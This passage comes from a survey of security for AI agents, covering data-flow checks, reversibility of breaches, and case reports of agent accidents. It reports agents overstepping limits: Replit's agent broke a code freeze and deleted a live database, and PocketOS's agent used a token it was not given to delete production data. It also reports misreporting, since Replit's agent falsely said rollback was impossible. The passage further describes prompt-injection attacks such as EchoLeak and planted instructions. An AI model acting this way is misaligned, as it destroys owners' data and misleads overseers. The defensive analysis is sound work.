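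Kim and colleagues compared FlowSh with an unrestricted shell whose user had to approve every potentially unsafe call, using 17 everyday office and research tasks. FlowSh cut approvals per completed task from 6.7 to 1.2, but the completion rate also fell, from 96.1% to 88.2%. Fewer requests should make people more careful with each one. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic as saying that users approve roughly 93% of the permission prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate. In 39 of 45 attacks on FlowSh, the first approval request the user saw was for the attack.

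They also ran the tasks with nobody to approve anything, and assumed the worst case, in which an attacker controls the model completely once planted text reaches it. All 51 attacks on the unrestricted shell succeeded, while none of the 40 on FlowSh did. But FlowSh now completed only 58.8% of the ordinary tasks. It finished all 24 runs of tasks whose data were all trusted or all public, but only 6 of the 27 runs that mixed untrusted data with confidential data.

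The number of tasks that agents fail because of data-flow rules will probably keep falling. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) have the agent write a small program in Haskell, a language whose compiler can reject a program that breaks a data-flow rule before it runs. They report completing more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL, an earlier system that derives the agent's plan from the user's request alone. Tasks that mix untrusted and confidential data will remain hard to handle safely, however good the engineering, because that mixture gives an attacker the chance to steal data.

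### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has all three parts of the trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. He had collected dozens of such attacks on commercial products, and he advised people who connect their own tools never to combine all three.

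In terms of labels, the trifecta is a context marked U that contains data with a limited set of readers, plus a recipient outside that set. An outgoing message fails both checks under exactly these conditions. Willison's rule applies to the whole agent, while FIDES and FlowSh check each call. FlowSh allows an agent to have all three capabilities as long as no single request combines them. Willison's rule is cruder, but it doesn't require labelling any files.

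The trifecta concerns theft. An agent that reads strangers' email and can delete files, but can't communicate with the outside, doesn't meet Willison's three conditions and could still wipe a disk. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to such cases. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
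- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Within one session an agent should have no more than two of these, unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it.

The words "change state" bring deletions and payments under the rule, but Meta's diagram at first marked the combination of A and C as safe. In an addition to his post *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do harm even without access to anything private. One of the framework's authors accepted the criticism, and Meta revised the diagram.

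Whether A and C are dangerous together depends on the meaning of B. If "sensitive systems" includes everything whose loss would hurt somebody, then an agent without B can't do much damage, almost by definition. If a developer takes the phrase to mean only secrets and important servers, they could easily overlook a shared folder of public photographs that has no other copy. The trust check avoids this problem because it blocks a deletion in an untrusted context whether or not anything secret is involved.

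### What each check stops

The Rule of Two has to cover changes of state separately because a rule about secrets doesn't. The two checks differ in the same way. The table applies each check alone to four things that could go wrong at the bakery. In the last two rows, the agent has read nothing untrusted.

| What the agent does | Trust check alone | Secrecy check alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the accounts to a stranger because of a planted sentence | Stops it | Stops it |
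| Deletes the backups because of a planted sentence | Stops it | Lets it through |
| Attaches the accounts to the wrong email by mistake | Lets it through | Stops it |
| Deletes the wrong folder by mistake | Lets it through | Lets it through |

In the first two rows, the trust check stops every attack that the secrecy check stops, and others too. A planted sentence can steer a call only if the model has read it, and reading it makes the context untrusted, whatever the call would do. The secrecy check covers only where data are sent, so it can't stop a deletion, which sends nothing. Costa and colleagues note that the secrecy check alone doesn't prevent prompt injection, though it limits the damage. Accordingly, their tests applied only the trust check to the tools for deleting files, sending money and changing passwords.

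This supports the causal claim well, at least where an attacker plants text. Someone who can build only one of the checks should build the trust check, which also protects against data theft. But this argument is about which control protects against more, and it would hold even if leaks were much more harmful than deletions.

In the last two rows, where there is no attacker, the trust check stops neither mistake and the secrecy check stops only one. Even that one can get through in practice, because under the rule that either check is enough, an agent with a trusted context may send private data to anybody, on the assumption that the user meant it to. This assumption is reasonable when the user named the recipient, but much less so when the model picked the wrong attachment. Kim and colleagues point out that an owner can catch such leaks by removing this exception from FlowSh, though doing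 so requires more approvals.

Neither check is designed to catch the mistaken deletion, although most of the real cases that Wang and colleagues collected had no attacker. The trust check might have stopped a few of them, but only because the agent happened to have read a web page first. Kolluri and colleagues say that information-flow control can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not against a model that hallucinates or misunderstands its task. Meta makes the same reservation about the Rule of Two. One of its examples of an acceptable design is a coding agent that can change a company's live systems with little human approval, provided it reads nothing untrustworthy. That agent follows the rule and would pass the trust check, but it could still wipe a production server by mistake.

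Some attacks also get past the checks. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reviews scientific papers and reads one that praises itself extravagantly. The paper contains no instruction and the agent makes no forbidden call, but the review is too favorable. An agent's actions can also leak secrets. If it opens a clinic's booking page only when a private file mentions an illness, the visit reveals something about the file to the clinic, even though the agent sent none of its contents. Costa and colleagues accept this weakness because removing it would mean forbidding almost every outgoing call after an agent has read a secret.

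### When the leak comes first

The causal claim must also account for stolen passwords. In one of Willison's examples, an attacker emails somebody's assistant and asks it to forward the owner's password-reset messages and then delete them. Forwarding the messages leaks them, and the attacker can then use them to set a new password, log in and change whatever the owner could change. None of those changes passes through the agent, so the labels on the agent's data can't prevent them. The last chance to prevent them is to block the forwarding, which either the secrecy check or the trust check can do. If the agent had instead pasted a password into a public post by mistake, only the secrecy check could have blocked it.

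Criminals already target credentials this way. Qu and colleagues describe ClawHavoc, a campaign that planted more than 1,000 malicious add-ons in ClawHub, a public catalogue for the agent OpenClaw. The add-ons collected passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, which anyone with the key can empty. Systems like FIDES and CaMeL rely on tools not being malicious, so an add-on that reads a key and sends it out on its own bypasses both checks. FlowSh narrows this gap for programs that the agent starts from the shell by monitoring what they read and where they connect.

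Any scheme that protects integrity first and secrets later is therefore poorly suited to passwords and keys. The safest arrangement is never to let the agent read the payment key. The payment tool can hold the key and use it only for calls that pass the trust check.

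## Which breaches can be undone

A payment tool can pay the wrong supplier even if it hides its key from the agent, so owners also need to know which breaches they could put right. A breach is recoverable if the owner can restore the earlier state, or an acceptable substitute, without too much expense or effort.

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents, divides actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those that have an exact inverse, those that allow only compensation, and those that are irreversible. An action has an exact inverse if a second action puts everything back as it was. Renaming a file has an exact inverse, but paying a supplier twice allows only compensation, such as a refund.

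The paper treats the agent's context separately from the outside world. An operator can always roll back the context by deleting everything after a certain point, but can undo only some actions in the outside world. This helps explain why leaks are so hard to reverse. The operator can delete a secret from the agent's context but not from a stranger's memory or hard disk. The classification also slightly understates the risk of reading. Opening a medical file changes nothing, so it counts as harmless, but the file's contents are now in the context and the agent may include them in its next message.

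| Breach | Can the owner undo it? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked password or key | Yes, by replacing it | Whatever somebody copied or changed with it first |
| Leaked health records | No | The patient's exposure, often for life |
| Leaked trade secret | No, though a court may stop a competitor from using it | The competitor's knowledge |
| Copied model weights | No | A working model that the owner can't switch off |
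| Deletion, with a sound backup | Yes | The loss of any work since the backup |
| Deletion that reaches the backups | Only from stray copies or by rebuilding | Gaps that nobody can fill |
| Silent alteration | Only if someone notices while a clean copy exists | Decisions that people based on the wrong data |
| Sent message | Only during the short delay that some mail programs allow | Whatever the recipient read or did, though a correction may help |
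| Payment through a bank or card company | Sometimes, if the owner acts quickly | Money that the recipient has already moved on |
| Cryptocurrency payment | Usually only if the recipient returns it | Often the whole loss |
| Physical effect | Damaged property usually, an injured person not always | Lost time or lasting injury |

Recovering from a leak depends largely on whether the owner can make the secret useless, for example by changing a password. A leaked diagnosis can't be fixed this way because it stays true. Stolen model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, will run on any suitable computer, which is one reason safety frameworks and laws single out their theft.

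Whether stolen money is recovered often depends on the first 48 hours, according to Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), an insurer's summary of its own claims. Coalition recovered money in 32% of the transfer frauds that customers reported in 2025 (Help Net Security, *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft*, 2026). An agent's mistaken payment to an honest supplier should be easier to recover than money sent to a thief.

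### Conditions for undoing a change

The essay on Schneier on Security that calls integrity the biggest security problem also lists recovery from an integrity breach among the questions that still need research. Some of the requirements are clear, though:

- A clean copy exists somewhere the fault could not reach.
- Somebody notices the error before the clean copies expire.
- The logs give a true account of what changed and when.
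- Nobody outside the system has acted on the error.

A backup fails the first condition if the agent's account can delete it. Shelley Ma, who leads incident response at Coalition's response firm, told Help Net Security that companies should make backups unalterable, isolate them from the working network and protect them with separate credentials. She also recommends regularly practicing full restores, since a company may otherwise discover that a backup is unusable only when it needs the data. Some companies, including Replit, have recovered data that an agent deleted, but only because a usable earlier copy existed.

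A saved copy may not be enough to undo a breach. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested recovery with files, the version-control program Git, the database SQLite and three web browsers. Recovery depended on which earlier state the system had saved, what had changed since, how the editor stored its text and how the user tried to restore it. Later changes are a problem because restoring last week's file also erases any good work done since.

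The second condition is that someone notices the fault before the company deletes its last clean backup. A company that keeps each backup for 30 days, for example, has to notice a fault within 30 days. Many faults could go unnoticed for longer. IBM's 2026 study of data breaches found that organisations took 183 days on average to identify one, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Intruders often hide, so customers or colleagues may spot an agent's honest mistakes sooner than that.

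Some mistakes, however, are hard to spot. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated long editing jobs in 52 professional fields, from computer code to music notation, with 19 models. The best models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content after 20 interactions. The errors were sparse, severe and silent, and they compounded as the work went on. Newer models may do better, but this pattern is worrying for anyone relying on backups.

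The third condition explains why a corrupted log is worse than a corrupted record. A single wrong record needs one correction, but staff use the log to find which records need correcting, so a wrong log puts every record it covers in doubt, including the correct ones. A corrupted backup has a similar effect. It does no visible harm until somebody restores it, and by then they may have overwritten the only good copy. Clark and Wilson's demand for a log that nobody can alter therefore applies to agents too, and an agent's own account of its actions is a poor substitute.

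Restoring a price list does not cancel the orders that customers placed at the wrong prices. A company can correct its own database alone, but it needs other people's cooperation to reverse what they did in response to the wrong data.

### An invented pharmacy

Suppose an online pharmacy uses an AI agent to enter the 10,000 orders it takes each day. The pharmacy backs up its records every midnight and keeps each backup for 30 days.

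At noon one day, the agent deletes the order database. The website stops working, so everybody notices. Staff restore the midnight backup and lose about 5,000 orders, most of which they can re-enter from payment records and confirmation emails. Some parcels go out late.

Now suppose the agent instead starts entering the wrong quantity in 0.5% of orders. That is 50 orders a day, few enough to pass for ordinary slips. By the time somebody notices the pattern, 40 days later, the agent has entered 400,000 orders, of which 2,000 are wrong. The oldest backup is 30 days old, so it already contains the 500 wrong orders from the first ten days. Restoring it would keep those errors and discard the 300,000 orders entered since, of which only 1,500 are wrong.

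A backup from before the fault could restore the agent's old settings and any older records that the agent had altered, but it wouldn't contain orders placed after it was made. The right quantities for those orders survive only in the customers' original requests. If the web server stores those requests where the agent can't write, a short program can compare them with the recorded orders and list the 2,000 errors. If the agent also keeps the file of requests and copies its mistakes into it, the two will match, and staff must check all 400,000 orders against the prescriptions. At one minute each, that would take about 6,700 hours, or nearly four years of one person's work.

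Even a perfect list of the wrong orders comes too late to stop most of them. If the pharmacy ships every order the next day, only the last 50 wrong parcels are still in the building, and the other 1,950 have gone out with the wrong number of tablets. A refund is acceptable if the tablets are vitamins, but a patient on a blood thinner may have run out or taken too much, and correcting the database will not help.

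In a third accident, the agent pastes the pharmacy's payment key into a public forum, and an employee replaces the key within an hour. If the payment company's log shows that nobody used the old key, nothing more needs to be done. But if that key also opened the customer database, someone could have copied the whole database in that hour, and replacing the key doesn't undo that.

Finally, suppose the agent emails the medical files of 40,000 customers to a stranger. The pharmacy still holds every file, so it has nothing to restore. It can warn the customers and ask the stranger to delete the copy. That request may work if the stranger is honest, as it did for the insurance agent with the faulty spreadsheet. If the stranger is dishonest, the customers stay exposed for as long as their diagnoses matter to an employer or a blackmailer.

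The deletion looks the most dramatic when it happens but does the least lasting damage. To protect integrity, a pharmacy should therefore worry more about errors that go unnoticed, and spend money on comparing its records with an independent source as well as on backups. Longer retention and daily comparisons would have caught most of the wrong orders early. None of these measures would bring back the medical files, although the pharmacy could have kept fewer of them or put them out of the agent's reach.

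### Encrypted data that thieves can read later

Post-quantum encryption is the best counterexample to the idea that integrity is more urgent than confidentiality. Much of the encryption used on the internet relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time, but a large quantum computer could solve some of them. A thief can copy encrypted files today and store them until such a computer can decrypt them. Post-quantum methods rely on different problems, which researchers expect to be too hard for a quantum computer as well.

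A quantum computer able to break today's encryption could also forge the digital signatures that show who issued a file and that nobody has altered it. But a forger couldn't do this until the machine exists, and couldn't change what a bank had already accepted. Owners who replace their signature methods before then lose nothing, but replacing their encryption at the same time won't protect secrets that thieves have already copied.

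Suppose the machine arrives in 15 years and a medical file must stay secret for 40. A file copied today would be readable for the last 25 of those 40 years. In general, data is at risk if it must stay secret for longer than the machine takes to arrive. A hospital that needs five years to change all its systems would replace its signatures ten years before the machine arrives, but anything thieves copied during those five years would still become readable.

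Integrity protection is sometimes urgent too. A satellite or a car may check software updates with a signature method that nobody can replace after manufacture, so its maker has to choose one now that will stay secure. For most data, though, confidentiality needs protecting sooner than integrity.

Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), by a US law firm, warns that adversaries are stockpiling encrypted data and reports that only 26% of organisations have begun a post-quantum project. In the same study, 53% of the breached organisations did not encrypt sensitive data both in storage and in transit, so thieves may be able to read much of what those organisations hold without a quantum computer.

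The same reasoning applies to agents that handle long-lived secrets, such as the one searching the hospital's archive. Their owners can't treat a leak as minor just because nobody has been able to use the data yet.

### Undo and rollback for agents

In *GoEX*, an early proposal to build repair into agents, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people find it easier to judge an action's result than to check the code beforehand, so a system should let the agent act and then offer the user an undo button. For example, the system could copy an email before deleting it. Saving every earlier state would take a lot of storage, so they suggested grouping actions and saving the state at intervals.

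Their opening example is an assistant that sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. An undo button can't reverse this once the time for recalling the message has passed. For such actions, they propose limiting the possible damage in advance, for instance by letting the agent read mail but not send it.

*NaSh* (2025), which describes a shell that takes instructions in ordinary language, proposes that online services offer a way to undo each request and state the conditions. A service might allow cancellation for an hour, or cancel a rented server without refunding the fee. If one request sets off several others, the earliest deadline applies to the whole chain. This would make the limits visible, but the services would have to cooperate.

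Other systems prepare the repair themselves. *POLAR* (2026) describes two of them. SagaLLM has a model write a compensating action for each step when it plans the work, and runs these actions in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions, and a separate undo agent works backwards through it. *POLAR* objects that people can examine the rollback only after it has run, so they can't catch a faulty repair beforehand.

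Agents' repairs sometimes go wrong. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied agents that write small programs to operate simulated apps. A program may fail after it has already changed some data. The agent then rewrites the program and carries on, possibly repeating a step that had already worked. The researchers estimate that 24.6% of these partial failures led to a harmful recovery whose damage remained at the end of the run. Blocking repeated requests would have been a poor remedy, because a filter that compared the content of requests would have matched all the harmful changes in only 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries they found. It would also have matched changes that the task required in 30 episodes.

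Agents that operate a computer the way a person does also struggle to restore an earlier state. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) found that even Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-CUA had limited success, and that EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open-source model tested, succeeded less than 1% of the time on average. Explicit recovery strategies helped the general-purpose models most. The paper suggests that models trained heavily on completing tasks may lose the ability to retrace their steps. Stronger models have appeared since, but it still seems wiser to leave restoration to ordinary software where possible.

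Software that undoes an agent's actions has to restore more than files. If it restores a folder but leaves the agent's context unchanged, the agent may carry on as though it had already done the work. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the environment together, and keeps a separate memory of the failed attempt so that the agent can learn from it. *ChronoMem* (2026) saves a version of an agent's entire long-term memory after every change, which an owner could use to remove a planted instruction. *ChronoMem* does not try to undo the agent's effects on outside services.

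### Holding actions back until the end

FlowSh checks the effects of each command before they become final. Other systems check only after the whole task is finished. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats an agent's task much like one of Clark and Wilson's transactions. If the task doesn't meet its conditions, the system rolls back the changes or compensates for them.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind, *Cordon*. File changes go into a shadow copy of the workspace, which the agent sees as if it were real. Messages and other outward actions wait in an outbox. Cordon also records which earlier results each action drew on. It then checks the whole task at once, and either makes the changes permanent and releases the messages or discards them all.

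In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to the team. Each step is routine, and the danger is visible only when the key is traced from the log to the message. In another, a cleanup command stays inside the permitted folder but would delete far more files than the policy allows. Cordon holds back the deletions and discards them before they reach the real folder. This delay protects the files here and also protects the secret key in the first example.

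Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Imitations of existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and noticed five too late, while Cordon stopped all 45. The team designed the tasks around the kinds of failure that Cordon addresses, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on other tasks. The team tested rollback on only five failed runs, and the agent could resume its work after rollback in all five.

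Cordon cannot undo an outside action after releasing it, and can only keep records that help with compensation. If the system crashes while a command is running, a person may have to work out how far the command got. Holding actions back also makes some jobs impossible. For example, an agent that must email a supplier and act on the reply cannot finish while its email waits in the outbox.

Owners therefore still need to know which calls should require approval. Waghmare and Sufi wrote rules that sort calls into five classes of reversibility, based on the tool and the details of the request. Their registry covers 536 tools. In 29 recorded runs where they could trace an attack to a particular action, a guard using these classes held back the action every time. A simpler rule, based on whether a call reads or writes, held it back in 18. The guard added only nine requests for approval across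 1,209 harmless runs.

The classes are less settled than those results suggest. Of 481 comparable tools, 118 had descriptions that implied a different class from the registry's. A reviewer working with AI help approved 148 ratings, only 75 of which matched the registry.

### What theft and destruction cost

If repair matters as much as the pharmacy example suggests, damage that owners can repair should cost less than damage they can't. Cost studies somewhat support this, although they mostly measure attacks by people rather than agents' mistakes.

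IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2024* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of attack. Destructive attacks, in which attackers delete data and wreck systems, cost $5.68 million on average. Attacks that stole data cost $5.21 million, and ransomware, in which attackers encrypt data and demand payment, cost $4.91 million, according to SecurityWeek. Destruction was about 9% more expensive than theft, but IBM studies data breaches, so the destructive attacks in its sample may well have exposed data too.

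In Coalition's newer figures, from its 2025 claims, theft led to larger average losses than encryption. Help Net Security gives an average loss of $138,000 for ransomware attacks that only encrypted data, $205,000 for those that only stole it and $299,000 for those that did both. The sums are smaller than IBM's because the two sources cover different organisations and count different costs. It makes sense that theft leads to larger losses, because a good backup replaces encrypted files, while a claim over stolen data, as Coalition notes, usually continues after the systems are running again. However, an attacker who wants to destroy data will try to destroy the backups too.

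These figures do not show whether integrity failures cost more than leaks. Encryption that leaves a usable backup is mainly a loss of availability, and Coalition's split has no separate category for destruction or unnoticed alteration. An agent's accidental leak may also cost its owner far less than a criminal's theft. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025), a study of publicly reported losses up to 2024, puts the latest median loss at $6,900 for accidental disclosure and insider misuse combined, and at $3.2 million for ransomware. Cyentia suspects that disclosure laws have brought many minor leaks into the records. One in ten of the disclosure and misuse incidents still cost $1.6 million or more.

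These are all costs to organisations, so they include the harm to a patient who loses a job after a leak, or falls ill after a wrong dose, only if the organisation has to pay for it. Even for the organisation, getting the data back is only part of recovery. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) counts an organisation as recovered when its operations are normal, it has met obligations such as fines, it has regained trust and it has put new safeguards in place. By that standard, 65% of the organisations studied were still recovering. Of those that had recovered, 76% had needed more than 100 days.

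Criminals are turning to data theft, which backups can't undo. At Resilience, another insurer, attacks that only stole data rose from 49% of extortion claims in the first half of 2025 to 65% in the second (Claims Journal, 2026). At Coalition, such attacks made up only 15% of ransomware claims, and another 70% combined theft with encryption, so the insurers evidently see different cases or classify them differently. Most attacks in both sets of claims involved theft. Ma therefore advises hospitals and banks to hold less sensitive data and keep it in separate stores, so that a thief finds less to use.

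## Case reports: what agents damaged or revealed, and what was recovered

Insurance claims mostly involve criminals who broke into a company, but the best-documented accidents with agents involved no break-in. In those accidents, the owners recovered most of their data, although several had at first believed it was gone. The cases in which agents revealed data or accessed systems they weren't allowed to are harder to judge, because it is unclear whether some of them harmed anyone.

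### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app on Replit, a platform where people create software by telling an AI agent what they want. The agent could run commands on the app's database. SaaStr admits in its own account that nobody there had realised how risky this access was. Replit used the same database for both testing and the live app, so an experiment could destroy real records.

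Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing, and had repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and almost as many company profiles. No attacker was involved. The deletion was a loss of integrity, and the agent made it worse by falsely telling Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback to an earlier saved state was impossible.

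The rollback worked, and the data was probably back within about a day. In Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduced, a complaint that the live database had been touched and the news of the successful rollback are both dated 18 July. Accounts differ on who restored the data. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered it manually, while an interview piece quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Both can be true if Lemkin used a rollback function that Replit had built.

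SaaStr writes that the agent "lied", in quotation marks, and that the false claim nearly prevented the recovery. But the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may simply have been wrong. Its statement that it had "panicked" before the deletion should also be treated with caution, because a model asked for its reasons generates a plausible explanation and has no record to consult. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to the shared database, and their offline reconstruction of the case supports this.

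Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, had announced separate databases for development and live data, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr welcomed both but doubted they would truly enforce a code freeze.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

The engineer Alexey Grigorev gave Claude Code control of the Amazon cloud account that hosted the DataTalks.Club course platform. The agent used Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud resources. Terraform records what it has built in a state file and treats anything missing from that file as nonexistent.

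Grigorev's post *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on his blog alexeyondata, traces the loss to his switch to a new computer. On the evening of 26 February, he was moving another website into the cloud setup that DataTalks.Club used. The agent had advised keeping the two sites separate, but sharing the setup saved him perhaps five to ten dollars a month. Terraform's state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform treated the account as empty and began building everything again.

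Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to remove the duplicates. Meanwhile he fetched the old state file and pointed the agent to it, so that it could compare the new resources with the old ones. Instead the agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live site, and ran the command that destroys everything listed in the file. By about 11 p.m. the site had lost its servers, its network and a database with two and a half years of homework and projects.

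Again there was no attacker. The deletion was a loss of integrity, and it also made the site unavailable for a day. The deletion request to Amazon covered the automatic backups, so they disappeared too. Grigorev upgraded to a faster support plan, which adds about 10% to his bill, and Amazon's staff found a copy that he couldn't see from his own account. They restored it exactly 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. The last nightly backup Grigorev knew of was 21 hours old at the time of the deletion, but he reports no gap in the coursework. Fortune (2026) gives the same outline.

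Grigorev calls the incident his own fault. The agent had announced that it would use the destroy command because that would be "cleaner and simpler", and he found this logical and let it go ahead. Requiring a person's approval before an irreversible step, a commonly recommended safeguard, helps only if the request shows what will be deleted. Grigorev now reads each plan and runs the commands himself. Every night, a program builds a fresh database from the latest backup and runs a query on it to check that the backup works.

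### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, used the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes. It could also read files elsewhere in the project, including one that held a token (a password used by software) for PocketOS's account at the hosting company Railway. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete databases.

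On Friday 24 April, the agent ran into credentials that didn't match. It looked for a token, found this one in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete the Railway storage volume that held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and involved no attack on PocketOS. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken.

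Crane wrote his post a little over a day later, when the case looked far worse than it does now. He reported that Railway stored a volume's backups inside the same volume, so they were lost with it, and that the newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the drivers who arrived to pick up cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

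Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* quotes Crane's message of 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up any backups. The deletion had spread to the customer's own backups, making them look unavailable in the dashboard. Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS is running again with all its data.

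So Crane accurately described what he could see, but more data had survived. Several later accounts are still wrong. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public catalogue, still lists significant data loss. After interviewing the head of a security vendor, Smith (2026) wrote in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent found an Amazon key and then went looking for the backups, which fits neither Crane's account nor Railway's. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports the recovery correctly but wrongly states that Anthropic operates Cursor.

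Other customers could not have counted on the same recovery. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a volume through the same kind of request and asked for any snapshot that might exist. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, an employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period covered only deletions made in the dashboard. Railway may have tried harder for PocketOS because Crane's post drew a great deal of attention, though neither side confirms this. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the 48-hour period now also covers deletions requested by software.

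Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token effectively carried full rights. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens were available, but conceded that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

PocketOS lost integrity and, for about 30 hours, availability because a secret token was stored where the agent could read it. The agent could not have deleted the database without that token, so better protection of the secret would have prevented the integrity failure. This case counts against the argument that integrity failures come first and leaks follow, although the token never reached an outsider.

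PocketOS, DataTalks.Club and SaaStr all recovered from a copy that the owner had at first believed lost. In each case the agent had destroyed the data it could reach, but the hosting company still had a copy that it couldn't reach. The owners had that clean copy partly by luck.

### A live database as scratch space, and 48,218 files

Around 28 July 2026, the developer of a personal website connected Claude Opus 5 to the site's live database and let it run commands and fix problems on its own. The security journalist Antipov (2026) describes the accident in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, based on the developer's Reddit post. The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a scratch database, which it empties before it starts, but the agent gave it the address of the live one.

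The command wiped all 22 tables, including users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. It then began to rebuild their structure from outdated instructions. Those instructions didn't include the tables for blog posts and access keys, so these two disappeared entirely.

This was a loss of integrity without an attacker. Unlike Replit's agent, this one reported the damage correctly. It wrote that it had to stop and check for harm, then that the database was destroyed and that it was at fault. An owner who hears this within minutes can start the recovery before new work overwrites anything. Recovery was still incomplete. Backups and copies elsewhere supplied much of the content, and most of it was "recovered or rebuilt", according to the AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page. The developer had to rework the site for this recovery, and neither account states how long it took.

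A report from September is much weaker evidence. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, whose headline includes the word "allegedly", a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. If so, the agent had permission to delete files in the project, and this was another loss of integrity with no sign of an attacker. The post has since disappeared, so it is hard to check the number or find out whether the developer had another copy of the files.

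An agent can also delete data because it has lost an instruction. Wang and colleagues describe an assistant built on OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. The user had told the assistant only to suggest which emails to delete. Because a model can work from only a limited amount of text, the software shortened the assistant's context as it filled up. This removed the instruction, and the assistant then deleted more than 200 emails.

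### A tip in the wrong unit

In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde controlled a cryptocurrency wallet and could send money to strangers on the social network X. Someone posted a sad story, and the agent sent a tip. According to Wang and colleagues, it got the unit wrong and transferred a large sum in a memecoin, a joke currency whose price depends mostly on attention.

Wang and colleagues put the sum at $441,000 but cite two news headlines with figures of $442,000 and $250,000. The figures probably differ because selling a large memecoin holding tends to lower the coin's price, which makes the holding hard to value. Wang and colleagues count the transfer as a mistake without an attacker, although the recipient had apparently asked for money.

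The wallet's owner would not have approved that payment, so this was an integrity failure. Wang and colleagues mention no repayment, which would have depended on the recipient's goodwill. Of all the wrongful changes described here, this one was probably the hardest to undo. It was probably also among the easiest to prevent, since a 100-dollar limit on tips, enforced by the wallet, would have stopped it even if the model never understood the unit.

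In another case that Wang and colleagues studied, the attacker was a trader. He or she got Grok, xAI's chatbot, to relay a message that caused a wallet agent to send tokens. The trader never had the wallet's private key, so keeping the key secret did not protect the tokens.

### EchoLeak, June 2025

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search a company's mail and documents. In June 2025 researchers showed that a specially written email could make it send data to an outsider, even if the recipient never clicked on anything. They named the weakness EchoLeak. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) adds that the user still had to ask Copilot something, because it didn't retrieve the email until then.

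The attackers were the researchers themselves, and confidentiality was at stake. A later paper by Reddy and Gujral calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit in its title, which is true in that it worked against a product on sale. However, Kumar and colleagues record it as a demonstration because they found no documented harm to any customer, and with no known victim, there was no data to recover.

EchoLeak is better evidence of what an agent with access to private mail can reveal than of the harm leaks have caused. It has no documented victim, so it doesn't belong in a total of realized harm. The lack of a documented victim is less reassuring for a leak than for a deletion, because owners are slower to notice a copied file than a missing one.

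### Screenshots in public

Coding agents often have permission to upload a programmer's work to GitHub, a site that stores both private and public software projects. Wang and colleagues, citing a report by the firm Glow Security, write that coding agents published internal screenshots in public projects under employees' accounts. Glow Security called the problem PixelLeak.

There was no attacker, so a check for planted instructions would not have helped. The agents did roughly what people asked, but the upload was a step for which a company would normally want someone's permission. The upload itself was the wrongful action that caused the leak, and a secrecy check would have stopped it.

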